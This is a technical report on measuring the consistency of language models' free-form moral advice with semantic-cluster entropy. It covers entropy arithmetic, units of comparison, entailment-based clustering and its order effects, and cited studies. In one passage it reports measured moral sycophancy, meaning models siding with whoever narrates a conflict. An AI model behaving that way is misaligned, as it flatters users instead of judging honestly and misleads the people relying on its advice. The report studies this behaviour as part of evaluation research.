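# Semantic-cluster entropy as a measure of consistency in free-form moral answers

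## Why free-form moral answers are grouped before they are scored

Semantic-cluster entropy measures how consistently a large language model (LLM) answers a question in its own words. An evaluator collects several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. Each group is a semantic cluster, and a complete division of the answers into clusters is a partition. If all the answers fall into one cluster, the entropy is zero, which evaluators interpret as perfect consistency.

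Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) devised the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* for factual questions, where answers that vary widely in meaning suggest that the model does not know the answer. Researchers have since applied the same idea to moral questions, though most tests of its components still use trivia, reading passages and arithmetic.

### Consistency without an answer key

Tests of factual knowledge come with a list of right answers, but for many moral questions nobody could write such a list without taking a side. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for measuring consistency instead, with a moral consistency score also called SaGE. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) treats correctness in moral judgment as undefined, so an evaluator cannot dismiss a changed verdict as noise around a true value.

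An evaluator can still check whether a model's answers are consistent, even without labels for the correct answers. If a model advises one person to tell a friend about an affair, and advises a second person in exactly the same position to keep quiet, something is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make the general argument in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that when two outputs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if no human can tell which. They tested this idea on chess engines, forecasts and legal judgments, and they assume that a true answer exists even where nobody knows it.

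In ethics that assumption is open to dispute. A moral sceptic may hold that neither piece of advice was true or false. Someone less sceptical may hold that both options are permissible in some dilemmas, so a model that recommends each half the time has arguably made no mistake. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 687 clear-cut scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. Most models were uncertain between the two actions in the ambiguous scenarios, and it is hard to call that uncertainty a defect.

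A weaker claim still holds despite the objection. If the advice changes while the situation stays the same, then something other than the situation decided it, either chance or the way the person told the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the influence of storytelling unfair because it favours people who are good at presenting their case.

### Where the answers come from

One way to get several answers is resampling, which means asking a model the same question several times with random sampling switched on. An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can draw each token at random from weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely candidate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes a resampling experiment with four models on moral and subjective scenarios, repeating each scenario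 six times. All four models were generally consistent. However, the prompts required a clear stance in at most 50 words, so the answers were far easier to compare than the paragraphs of advice a chatbot normally produces.

The other way is a paraphrase set: several wordings of one question that are meant to ask the same thing. If the evaluator switches random sampling off, so that the model always takes the likeliest token, any difference between the answers has to come from the wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this with 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, yet for some combinations of model and dataset as many as 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. (That count is a severe one, since a single deviant answer is enough to put a whole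 set on the wrong side.)

There is less evidence for moral questions, though it looks more reassuring. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families kept the same binary verdict on nine or ten out of ten pairs of paraphrases. With only ten pairs, the confidence intervals extend roughly 20 percentage points either way.

A paraphrase set is useful only if its members ask the same question, which can be hard to establish for moral questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small surface edits changed the verdict in 7.5% of cases, about what chance would produce, since the models disagreed with themselves at rates of 4% to 13% on unedited dilemmas. Retelling the story from another point of view changed the verdict in 24.3% of cases. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged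 that all of them preserved the core conflict. Still, people shade their own stories, so a model that discounts a first-person account for this reason is arguably not being inconsistent.

The answers to be grouped can come from resampling the same prompt or from paraphrasing it, and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists both methods. Their scores are not interchangeable, because resampling measures variation due to chance, while paraphrasing measures variation due to wording, or to both if sampling is left on.

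### Shannon entropy, and what counts as an outcome

The number at the end of the procedure is a Shannon entropy, after the mathematician Claude Shannon. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i .$$

This report uses natural logarithms, so entropy is measured in nats. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 0.5 each, and its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a lower entropy, 0.33 nats, because the next toss is easier to guess. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For $k$ outcomes, the maximum entropy is ln $k$, reached when all are equally likely. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) applies this formula to repeated runs of a model. The entropy is zero if every run gives the same answer, and ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, if five runs give five different answers.

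The formula also shows why the source of the answers matters. Imagine a model that always recommends telling the friend under one wording of the question and always recommends silence under another. Resampling either wording gives an entropy of zero. Pool the answers to the two wordings in equal numbers and the entropy is 0.69, the same as for a fair coin. In general, when each wording has equal weight,

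pooled entropy = average entropy within a wording + divergence between wordings.

Scherrer and colleagues report the two parts separately for this reason. They found that some models were uncertain about clear-cut moral scenarios because their answers changed with the phrasing, while others were uncertain however the question was phrased. A pooled figure alone would have hidden this difference.

The entropy formula uses only each outcome's share, not its meaning, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an outcome. This is trivial for a coin toss, but with free text it takes most of the effort.

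The example is invented. A model receives the question "Should you tell your friend about their partner's infidelity?" ten times and gives ten answers, no two of them in the same words. They are of four kinds:

- **Tell at once (three answers).** "Yes, and soon. Your friend is making decisions about their life without something they have every right to know."
- **Tell, after giving the partner a chance to confess (three answers).** "Yes, but speak to the partner first. Give them a few days to own up, and if they don't, tell your friend yourself."
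- **Stay out of it (three answers).** "No. This is for the two of them to sort out, and you could lose the friendship by stepping in."
- **It depends on what the friend would want (one answer).** "That depends on your friend. Some people would want to know whatever it cost them, and others would much rather not."

If an evaluator treats every distinct string of words as a separate outcome, each of the ten answers has a share of one tenth, and the entropy is ln 10, about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. The entropy would be the same if all ten answers had advised telling right away, each in slightly different words. Full agreement would therefore get the same score as complete disagreement. Nearly every free-form moral question would get this score too, because two paragraphs of advice hardly ever match word for word.

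Counting shared words does not solve this problem. "You should tell your friend" and "you should not tell your friend" differ by one word, while two answers that both recommend telling may share almost no words.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate grouping with a factual example, in which a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two answers into one cluster lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects that the model is nearly sure.

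Grouping also helps in practice, at least on questions whose answers can be checked. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured how well each kind of entropy predicts which answers are wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, all factual or arithmetical, grouped entropy averaged 0.790 and ungrouped entropy averaged 0.691. Nobody can run the same test on contested moral questions, because they have no answer key. The case for grouping moral answers therefore relies on the argument from the ten strings and an analogy with factual questions.

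### The steps in order

1. **Collect the answers**, by resampling or from a paraphrase set. Farquhar and colleagues used ten per question for sentence-length answers.
2. **Choose the unit of meaning.** An evaluator may compare bare verdicts, or verdicts with their conditions, or the reasons as well. Scherrer and colleagues kept only which of two listed actions the model had picked. With the ten invented answers this step decides whether the six in favour of telling have one meaning or two.
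3. **Group the answers** into a partition. The evaluator may test whether two answers follow from each other, compare numerical representations of the texts, or hand the decision to a second language model.
4. **Compute the entropy** over the clusters. The simplest version takes the share of answers in each cluster as its probability, whereas Kuhn and colleagues' formula also draws on the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words.
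5. **Normalise**, by dividing the entropy by the largest value it could have taken, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

If each of the four kinds of answer forms its own cluster, the shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

$$H = -3\,(0.3 \ln 0.3) - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 1.31 \text{ nats.}$$

Dividing the entropy by ln 10, the maximum for ten answers, gives 0.57, while dividing it by ln 4, the maximum for four clusters, gives 0.95. Both are defensible, so a reader who sees only "normalised entropy" in a paper has to find out which divisor it used.

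Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had models pick from five fixed verdicts, so ln 5 was the natural divisor for entropy. Over 15 resamples of each of 200 moral dilemmas, normalized entropy averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Because the fixed verdicts grouped the answers in advance, these results don't show how well an evaluator could have grouped free-form answers to the same dilemmas.

### Consistency is not correctness

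If all ten answers had been "stay out of it", the entropy would be zero, but the advice might still be bad. The absence of contradictions is only weak evidence in a model's favor, although a contradiction does count against it. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it has learned a common misconception from its training text. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and every random resample (15 in that work) has the same meaning.

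In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) even reports that more self-consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after accounting for how much medicine the models knew. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict vulnerability on that concept, so the finding applies to differences between models and does not show which of a model's answers to distrust.

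The closest evidence on moral questions comes from De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet's *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). They trained a small language model by having it argue moral dilemmas and rewarding the arguments it judged better. Reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% afterwards, so by that measure it became about twice as consistent. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable, a task with reference answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

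Its moral sycophancy, meaning its tendency to side with whichever party to a conflict is telling the story, hardly changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. Resampling would probably miss this failing altogether, because a model that dependably agrees with the person asking gives that person the same verdict every time, so the entropy of its answers is close to zero.

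## What counts as the same moral answer

Two of the ten invented answers about the unfaithful partner begin "Yes, and soon" and "Yes, but speak to the partner first." They have the same meaning if the evaluator is interested in whether the friend ought to find out, but not if the evaluator is interested in what the person asking should do tomorrow. An evaluator therefore has to say in what respect two answers must be alike before choosing a tool to group them.

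With factual questions, it is usually easy to overlook the need to define what counts as the same answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are plainly the same answer to someone who asked for a capital city. A moral answer usually contains a verdict, some advice and some reasons, and two answers can match on one of these and differ on the others. If the evaluator doesn't specify what has to match, the tool will still apply some standard of sameness, usually one learned from its training examples, and nobody will know exactly what the score measures.

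### Four units of comparison

The coarsest way to compare answers is by verdict, meaning whether an act is permissible or whether one ought to do it. Of the ten answers, six favour telling the friend, three oppose it and one does neither. But the "stay out of it" answers give the risk of losing the friendship as a reason against telling, which hardly shows that telling would be wrong. An evaluator who codes for permissibility might have to put them with the six.

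*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, the May 2026 comparison of five frontier model families, uses a binary verdict. Each model filled in a fixed form for 100 scenarios, so nobody had to interpret prose. The high agreement on its ten paraphrase pairs was agreement on that verdict alone. The form also asked for the ethical framework behind the verdict, from a list of six options, and this was less stable. Over three repeats, the verdict varied on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the framework on between 4 and 22, depending on the model and its settings. (Some of that gap is to be expected, since six options leave more room for change than two.)

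Verdicts can also be finer than yes or no. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the answer gives no verdict. Across all their rewrites of the dilemmas, including those that added remarks meant to sway the judge, 12.4% of verdicts changed. But 42.0% of those changes did not affect whether the narrator was to blame, for example when the verdict moved from "everyone" to "the narrator alone". An evaluator who checked only whether the narrator was to blame would not have counted these changes.

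The choice of unit matters even more when comparing models. Weighting the published rates by the number of rewrites of each kind gives a flip rate of about 12% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for Qwen2.5. However, only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen2.5's. The coarser unit counts only these flips, which lowers the rates to roughly 3% and 10%. The coarser unit is also easier to apply. Two people who labelled a sample of free-form replies agreed on 66.1% of the five-way labels and 88.7% of the two-way ones.

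The second unit is the recommended action, which usually suits advice better than the verdict does because the person asking has to do something. Sorting the ten answers by action gives groups of three, three, three and one, since going straight to the friend and confronting the partner first are different actions. The largest group shrinks from six to three, even though the answers are the same.

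*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) applied this unit to open-ended answers. Each of its 285 prompts describes a person or animal in little danger and an object about to be damaged. In one, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. Nine models each answered every prompt four times. Eight explained in prose which they would deal with first and why, and the ninth gave only its choice. Language-model judges labelled the prose answers by what the model would deal with first, ignoring the reasons.

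With each model on its lowest thinking setting, MiniMax M3 chose the same side every time on 24.91% of prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 92.28%, the lowest and highest shares of any model. MiniMax M3's share rose to 83.86% when it could decide how long to think. The prompts never mention morality, and they weigh a slight risk to a living thing against damage to property, so the figures may not apply to more serious dilemmas. Still, the experiment is convincing evidence that free-text answers can be clearly labelled by the action they choose. The two judges who first labelled every answer agreed on about 99% of answers for most models, but on only 84% for the Qwen models.

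The principle that an answer appeals to is a third unit, and it cuts across the first two. Suppose that one of the three "tell at once" answers cites the friend's right to know, another cites loyalty, and the last cites the risk of a sexually transmitted infection. By principle they fall into three groups, though all three give the same advice. It can also happen the other way round, since respect for the friend's own wishes might support telling in one answer and "it depends" in another. (SaGE works near this level, with one-sentence rules of thumb inferred from the answers.)

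In *Conscience conflict?* (2025), Hota and Jokinen collected both an action and a principle for each response. They gave five open models six dilemmas, ten times each, for 300 responses. In one dilemma, a maid of honour discovers that her best friend's fiancé is an embezzler, but a confidentiality agreement forbids her to say so. The models had to choose one of three options and justify the choice in free text. A single annotator then assigned each justification one of seven codes, such as duty, care, virtue or overall welfare.

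Two of the published justifications for telling the friend show how hard it is to sort answers by moral principle. The annotator coded one as virtue because it mentions trust and betrayal, and the other as care because it mentions the harm of a marriage built on lies. But the first also describes the friend's well-being as "paramount", and the second also appeals to the value of an honest relationship. Another annotator might reasonably have swapped the codes or given both the same one. Without a second annotator, we can't tell how much of the measured variety in principles came from the models.

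The strictest unit is the full set of reasons. Hardly any two paragraphs of advice give exactly the same reasons, so clusters tend to contain one answer each, and the entropy approaches its maximum, as it does when counting distinct strings. Mahajan, in *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), scored answers instead of clustering them. He put three dilemmas to three open models ten times each and scored every answer on eleven ethical perspectives, using keyword counts and closeness to stock statements of each theory.

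Mahajan then measured consistency as the cosine similarity between profiles, which is 1 when two answers draw on the eleven perspectives in the same proportions. The averages were between 0.891 and 0.926, but profiles without negative entries tend to have fairly high similarity anyway. A bigger problem is that the profiles don't record which option an answer chose, so an answer in favour of disclosure and an answer against it could have the same profile. He also reports an entropy, but it measures how widely a single answer spreads over the eleven perspectives, not how much answers disagree with each other.

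### Answers that resist sorting

Some answers will not fit neatly into a cluster, whatever unit the evaluator uses. The evaluator can give them a cluster of their own, merge them into an existing cluster or exclude them, and each choice changes what the score measures.

The tenth invented answer makes its advice conditional on what the friend would want. If conditional answers get their own cluster, "it depends" counts as a position, and a model that always takes it gets a perfect consistency score. That score is fair as long as the condition stays the same. But "tell them if they'd want to know" and "tell them if they're about to get married" are different advice, and a single cluster for all conditional answers would count them as the same.

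Merging a conditional answer with a definite one makes sense when the question already settles the condition. If the person asking has mentioned that the friend would want to know, then "it depends on what they'd want" means "tell them". Otherwise the evaluator has to guess the missing fact, and the score partly reflects that guess. Excluding the answer leaves six in favour of telling and three against, and the score then covers only the model's definite answers. When an answer makes a clear choice but adds a hypothetical caveat, Li and colleagues sensibly told their judges that the caveat doesn't overturn the choice unless the answer applies it to the situation at hand.

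Some answers set out both sides without choosing one. Unlike conditional answers, they would not become advice if more facts about the friend were known. If they get their own cluster, a model that never takes sides scores as perfectly consistent, which is accurate even though the person who asked gets no advice. If the evaluator instead merges each such answer with the side it seems to favour, the score depends on how well the evaluator can detect a leaning, and an answer may appear to favour one side only because it lists that side last.

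Excluding replies that contain no verdict can remove a large part of the data. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a dilemma with no instructions, 21.0% of the replies contained no verdict, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% under two of their structured prompts. They kept "no verdict" as a separate category. If they had dropped those replies, the remaining ones would have over-represented dilemmas on which models more often give a verdict, which may well be the easier ones.

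Refusals raise a similar problem. Suppose a model answers "tell your friend" five times and declines to give personal advice five times. The entropy is 0.69 nats if refusals form their own cluster and zero if they are excluded. The first figure describes what users experience, since half of them get help and half don't. The second describes the model's moral view, so far as it states one. Merging refusals with "stay out of it" is a mistake, even though both leave the friend uninformed, because only advising silence is a substantive answer. An evaluator who clusters answers by recommended action should also count the maid of honour's "say nothing" as a choice, although Hota and Jokinen coded one justification for it as moral uncertainty.

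Li and colleagues excluded refusals from their consistency score, along with every other answer from which their judges could not identify a single first action. A prompt with one decision and three refusals therefore counts as fully consistent, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. This hardly matters in their data, because such answers made up at most about 1.5% of any model's total. The same rule would discard about one in five of the uninstructed replies that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected.

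Long answers that make several claims are probably the most common difficulty. A typical reply might recommend telling the friend, warn against doing it by text message, suggest talking to the partner first and add that the friend may be angry. The evaluator can group answers by their main recommendation, but the score then measures agreement on that recommendation alone. If answers must match on every claim to share a cluster, most long answers will end up alone, and the score will partly measure length. Excluding answers that don't reduce to one claim biases the sample towards short, blunt replies. The evaluator can also split each answer into claims and compare those. This shows where the answers differ, but it makes the claim the unit of comparison and gives longer answers more weight.

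Li and colleagues' judges also treat an answer as a non-decision if it contains an unresolved contradiction. These contradictions therefore don't lower the consistency score, even though they are the plainest kind of inconsistency. An evaluator who wants to catch them has to count such answers separately.

### Different reasons for the same verdict

If a model says "tell your friend" ten times and gives a different justification each time, it is consistent when we compare its answers by verdict or action, but inconsistent when we compare them by principle. Someone has to decide whether the variation in reasons is a fault.

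The argument that it is a fault is that a principle should also settle other cases, and different principles settle them differently. A friend's right to know also covers the partner's gambling debts, whereas a concern about infection does not. If the model's choice of principle is random, its advice may be consistent on this question and erratic on the next. Hota and Jokinen similarly interpret their results as a lack of ethical coherence, though they allow that the variety may reflect human pluralism. However, much of the variation they describe is between dilemmas. All five models gave welfare-based reasons in a dilemma about a collapsing bridge, while virtue was more prominent in one about an office promotion. People also vary their reasons in this way, and semantic-cluster entropy doesn't measure this variation because it compares several answers to one question.

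There is better evidence that changing the reason can change the action. Li and colleagues inserted a sentence partway through four models' reasoning, stating that protecting a living being should take priority over property. The share of answers that put the person or animal first was 19 to 38 percentage points higher than with a neutral sentence of the same length. If a principle can influence answers that much, an evaluator has some cause for concern when it appears in only half the runs.

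A person can hold one view for several compatible reasons and mention only some of them at a time. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, can bear on a single act. On a theory like his, an answer that cites loyalty and an answer that cites harm may each express part of the same judgment.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people to label 500 short moral cases and, for some cases, to choose the principles behind their label from a list of ten based on Ross's duties. The annotators agreed on 88.1% of the labels. The researchers measured how far two annotators' principles overlapped by dividing the number both chose by the number at least one chose. This overlap averaged only 0.420 for everyday moral cases and 0.265 for cases about duties and excuses.

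Overlap can be this low even when the underlying view is the same. If someone always has the same five reasons and mentions two of them at random each time, two of their answers will have an average overlap of 0.30, which is in the same range as the human figures. Machidon and colleagues compared different people with each other, so their data don't measure how much one person's reasons vary from day to day. Still, the data are evidence against treating shifting reasons as a defect peculiar to language models. The frontier models agreed with one another on principles more than the people did, with overlaps of 0.687 and 0.478 respectively.

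Both arguments assume that a model's stated reasons are connected to its verdict, which is in doubt. Machidon and colleagues warn against treating a model's rationale as evidence of what caused its judgment. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which grades moral explanations by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages, reports that some models justify low-stage choices with high-stage reasons. It also found that the stage of the justifications was almost uniform across dilemmas. Coding justifications by stage may therefore show rigid consistency where coding them by ethical theory, as Hota and Jokinen did, shows fragmentation, though the two works tested different models and dilemmas.

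A model's label for its own reasoning is no more reliable. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, GPT-5.5 called its answer to the classic trolley problem utilitarian. The answer did rely on five lives being saved and one lost, but it also included the point that the lone worker's death is less directly a means to the rescue than in some other versions of the problem, and a pure utilitarian would give that difference no weight.

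We can test whether different reasons belong to one view by altering the case until they conflict. Suppose the friend once said they would never want to hear about an affair, but the affair exposes them to an infection. Respect for the friend's wishes now favours silence, and concern for their health favours telling. If the model gives the same advice each time it is asked about the altered case, its reasons in the original case were probably parts of a single view that ranks them. If its advice varies, its reasoning was unstable even though its verdicts on the original case agreed.

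*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes an experiment close to this test. The experiment keeps the scenario and the ethical school of thought fixed and varies the framing of the question to bring out slightly different moral tensions. The paper reports significant inconsistency in several leading models, but some of it could be legitimate, since slightly different tensions may deserve slightly different answers. Until someone has run the test itself on a model, evaluators do better to score actions and principles separately, because a combined score would treat a change of advice and a change of emphasis as the same thing.

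## Grouping answers by two-way entailment

Two answers have the same meaning under a common test, bidirectional entailment, if each follows from the other. Kuhn and colleagues used this test to group answers. They used a natural language inference (NLI) model to check whether one answer follows from another.

An NLI model takes two texts in a fixed order and assigns a probability to each of three labels. Entailment means the second text follows from the first, contradiction means they cannot both be true, and neutral covers everything else. "The partner has been unfaithful for a year" entails "The partner has been unfaithful". If we swap the texts, the right label is neutral, since the affair may have lasted only a week. An evaluator therefore has to run the model twice, once in each direction, to check whether two answers are equivalent.

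Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by people. Its classifications are therefore closer to what readers ordinarily infer from a sentence than to strict logic.

### The clustering algorithm

An answer is often not a complete statement on its own. "Paris" entails very little without the question "What is the capital of France?", and "Yes, and soon" also depends on its question. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before comparing two answers.

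Testing answers for two-way entailment is simple with resampling, because they all reply to the same question. With a set of paraphrases, each answer has to stay paired with the wording that prompted it, because "Yes" to "Should you tell your friend?" means the opposite of "Yes" to "Should you keep quiet?"

The algorithm then takes the answers one at a time:

```
clusters = [[answer 1]]
for each answer a, from answer 2 to answer M:
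    for each cluster c in clusters:
        r = the first answer in c
        forward  = NLI(question + r, question + a)
        backward = NLI(question + a, question + r)
        if forward and backward are both "entailment":
            add a to c
            move on to the next answer
    if no cluster has accepted a:
        open a new cluster containing only a
return clusters
```

The first answer in a cluster represents the whole cluster, so a new answer never has to match the other members. (The published pseudocode has no line for moving on after a match. Taken literally, it would also open a new cluster for every answer it had just placed, but the comments beside it make the intention clear.)

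The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers agree. If no two of the $M$ answers match, the algorithm compares all $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, with two calls to the NLI model for each pair. For ten answers, that is 45 pairs and 90 calls. If all ten match, it compares only nine pairs, with 18 calls. Grouping the ten invented answers into their four kinds, in the order listed, would take 18 pairs and 36 calls.

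Grouping Kuhn and colleagues' factual answers mostly took little computation, because the answers formed few clusters. Ten answers formed 1.27 clusters on average for reading-comprehension questions the model answered correctly, and 3.89 for trivia questions it got wrong. Moral advice is likely to form more clusters, because the answers can disagree on more points.

In a check against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two datasets, the classifier agreed with the labels on 92.7% of the trivia samples and about 95% of the reading-comprehension samples. However, most answers to a reading-comprehension question meant the same thing, so a rule that called every pair equivalent might also have scored well on that dataset.

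Small error rates also accumulate over repeated comparisons. Suppose that ten answers all mean the same and that the classifier recognises each matching pair with probability 0.927, independently of the others. The chance that all nine comparisons succeed is $0.927^9$, or about 0.51. Wrongly splitting off one answer raises the entropy from zero to 0.33 nats, so under these assumptions a perfectly consistent model would look somewhat inconsistent on about half of questions.

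The classifier also needs well-formed text. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical mixtures of words from the reading passage, and the classifier's accuracy on 100 hand-labelled cases fell to 61%.

The algorithm works with any model that can label entailment. Farquhar and colleagues compared DeBERTa with general-purpose language models and chose GPT-3.5, whose labels agreed well with those of human raters. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) used DeBERTa for short answers and GPT-3.5 for whole sentences. Both papers used questions with known answers, so choosing a classifier for moral advice on the basis of their results assumes that those results carry over.

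### Strict and relaxed rules

The pseudocode uses a strict rule, which requires entailment in both directions. A relaxed rule lets two answers share a cluster if at least one direction is entailment and neither is contradiction. The two rules differ only when one direction is entailment and the other is neutral, which typically happens when one answer says everything the other does and adds something.

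Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the strict rule causes an error. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year, but the year does not entail the date, so the answers formed two clusters and the method wrongly flagged a correct answer as a likely fabrication. The relaxed rule would have put the answers in one cluster. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the split would have been right in another context, so neither rule is correct for every question.

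### Why the order of the answers matters

Sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. The algorithm relies on this when it compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster. But an NLI model labels each pair separately, so its labels may not be transitive.

Consider these three answers:

- **A:** "Yes, tell your friend."
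- **B:** "Yes, your friend ought to hear about it from you."
- **C:** "Your friend ought to know, and you are the one to say so."

Suppose the classifier finds two-way entailment between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. If B comes first, A and C both match it, so all three answers share a cluster and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins it, but C doesn't match A and gets its own cluster. The clusters then hold two thirds and one third of the answers, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Starting with C also gives 0.64 nats, with A alone instead of C.

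The answers and the classifier's labels are the same in every case, but the score depends on which answer comes first. The average score over the six possible orders is 0.42.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not find it a noticeable problem in practice, because the equivalences in their outputs were usually clear-cut. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the labels directly on factual answers and found that entailment was transitive in 97.0% of cases and contradiction held in both directions in 92.8%. These results are reassuring for short factual answers, but paragraphs of moral advice probably contain more of the borderline pairs that make the order matter.

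With the relaxed rule, the order of the answers can change the clusters even if every entailment label is right. "You must tell your friend today" entails "You may tell your friend", and so does "You must give the partner a week and then tell your friend". If the permissive answer comes first, the other two join its cluster, although nobody could follow both instructions. If either of the others comes first, the two conflicting instructions go into separate clusters. An evaluator can detect such cases by shuffling the answers and clustering them again. If the entropy changes, a single figure is misleading, and the evaluator should report the average and range across orderings.

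### Entailment between moral answers

The table below applies both rules to pairs of moral answers. The labels follow from the definition of entailment, so a real NLI model may label some pairs differently.

| First answer | Second answer | First to second | Second to first | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must tell your friend | You may tell your friend | entailment | neutral | apart | together |
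| Tell your friend, who has a right to know | Tell your friend | entailment | neutral | apart | together |
| Tell your friend | Tell your friend if they would want to know | entailment | neutral | apart | together |
| Tell your friend, who has a right to know | Tell your friend, who could catch an infection | neutral | neutral | apart | apart |
| Tell your friend | Don't tell your friend | contradiction | contradiction | apart | apart |

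The strict rule separates every pair, although only the last pair contains opposite advice. If a model gave each answer in a pair five times out of ten, the entropy would be 0.69 nats for every row. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model reversed its advice or just mentioned an extra reason in half of its answers.

Adding a reason makes an answer stronger, because it now contains a further claim, while adding a condition makes it weaker, because the advice now covers fewer situations. Either change breaks the equivalence, but the relaxed rule treats both as agreement. That seems right for an added reason. It's less clearly right for an added condition, since someone whose friend would rather not know gets definite advice from only one of the answers.

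Unconditional advice also entails conditional advice less reliably than the table suggests, because moral advice usually has unstated exceptions. Someone who says "tell your friend" is unlikely to accept "tell your friend even if it puts them in danger", so a careful reader might label some of these pairs neutral or even contradictory.

The words "must" and "may" cause a similar difficulty. In standard logics of obligation, whatever you must do, you may also do. In conversation, though, "you may tell your friend" suggests that you don't have to, which conflicts with "you must". A model trained on human labels could use either reading, and the relaxed rule groups the two answers only if the model uses the logical one.

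Answers that give the same advice for different reasons stay in separate clusters even under the relaxed rule. An answer that cites the right to know does not entail one that cites the risk of infection, or vice versa, so the label is neutral in both directions. Ten answers that all recommend telling, each for a different reason, would form ten clusters under either rule.

Longer answers make all this worse, because one answer entails another only if every claim in the second follows from the first. An evaluator who applies two-way entailment to whole paragraphs is therefore comparing full sets of reasons, perhaps without meaning to.

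Farquhar and colleagues warn that equivalence is harder to apply to long passages, because their claims may agree only in part. The sentence-length answers in their main tests averaged 96 characters, about the length of the invented "stay out of it" answer. For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split these into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could have answered. The original model answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropies over the questions for each claim.

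An evaluator could treat moral advice the same way. If only the recommended action matters, a simpler method is to reduce each answer to one sentence stating that action and compare those sentences. This removes the reasons, but any mistake in a summary carries over into the clusters.

### Keeping one-way entailment

Dong and colleagues argue that semantic entropy overstates uncertainty when answers differ in detail but are compatible. One of their examples is a model that sometimes answers "in the 1920s" and sometimes "in the early 20th century". The more precise answer implies the vaguer one, so the two are consistent. *SeSE* (2025) raises a related objection to measures that link answers by symmetric similarity, since a symmetric link cannot represent a one-way implication.

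Dong and colleagues' alternative is called Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU). It starts from the same strict clusters, with DeBERTa as the classifier, but also uses the one-way entailments and contradictions that semantic entropy discards. It has four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each cluster to every cluster that it entails. Arrows run from specific answers to more general ones.
2. Find the roots, which are the clusters with no arrow pointing to them. These are the most specific answers.
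3. Give each root its own share of the answers plus the shares of all the clusters it entails. Rescale these totals so that they sum to one, and compute their entropy, $H_{\text{roots}}$.
4. Find $D$, the fraction of pairs of roots that contradict each other, and use it to increase the score:

$$\text{LGU} = (1 + D)\,H_{\text{roots}} .$$

Suppose a model answers "tell your friend" four times, "tell your friend, who has a right to know" three times and "tell your friend, who could catch an infection" three times. Semantic entropy treats these as three unrelated outcomes and gives 1.09 nats. In LGU, the two answers with reasons are the roots, and both entail the plain one. Each root's own 0.3 plus the plain answer's 0.4 makes 0.7, which rescales to 0.5. The roots do not contradict each other, so $D$ is zero and LGU is ln 2, or 0.69.

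The next table compares the two scores for ten answers split five and five, again assuming faultless labels.

| Five answers | Five answers | Semantic entropy | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell your friend | Tell your friend, who has a right to know | 0.69 | 0 |
| Tell your friend, who has a right to know | Tell your friend, who could catch an infection | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tell your friend | Don't tell your friend | 0.69 | 1.39 |
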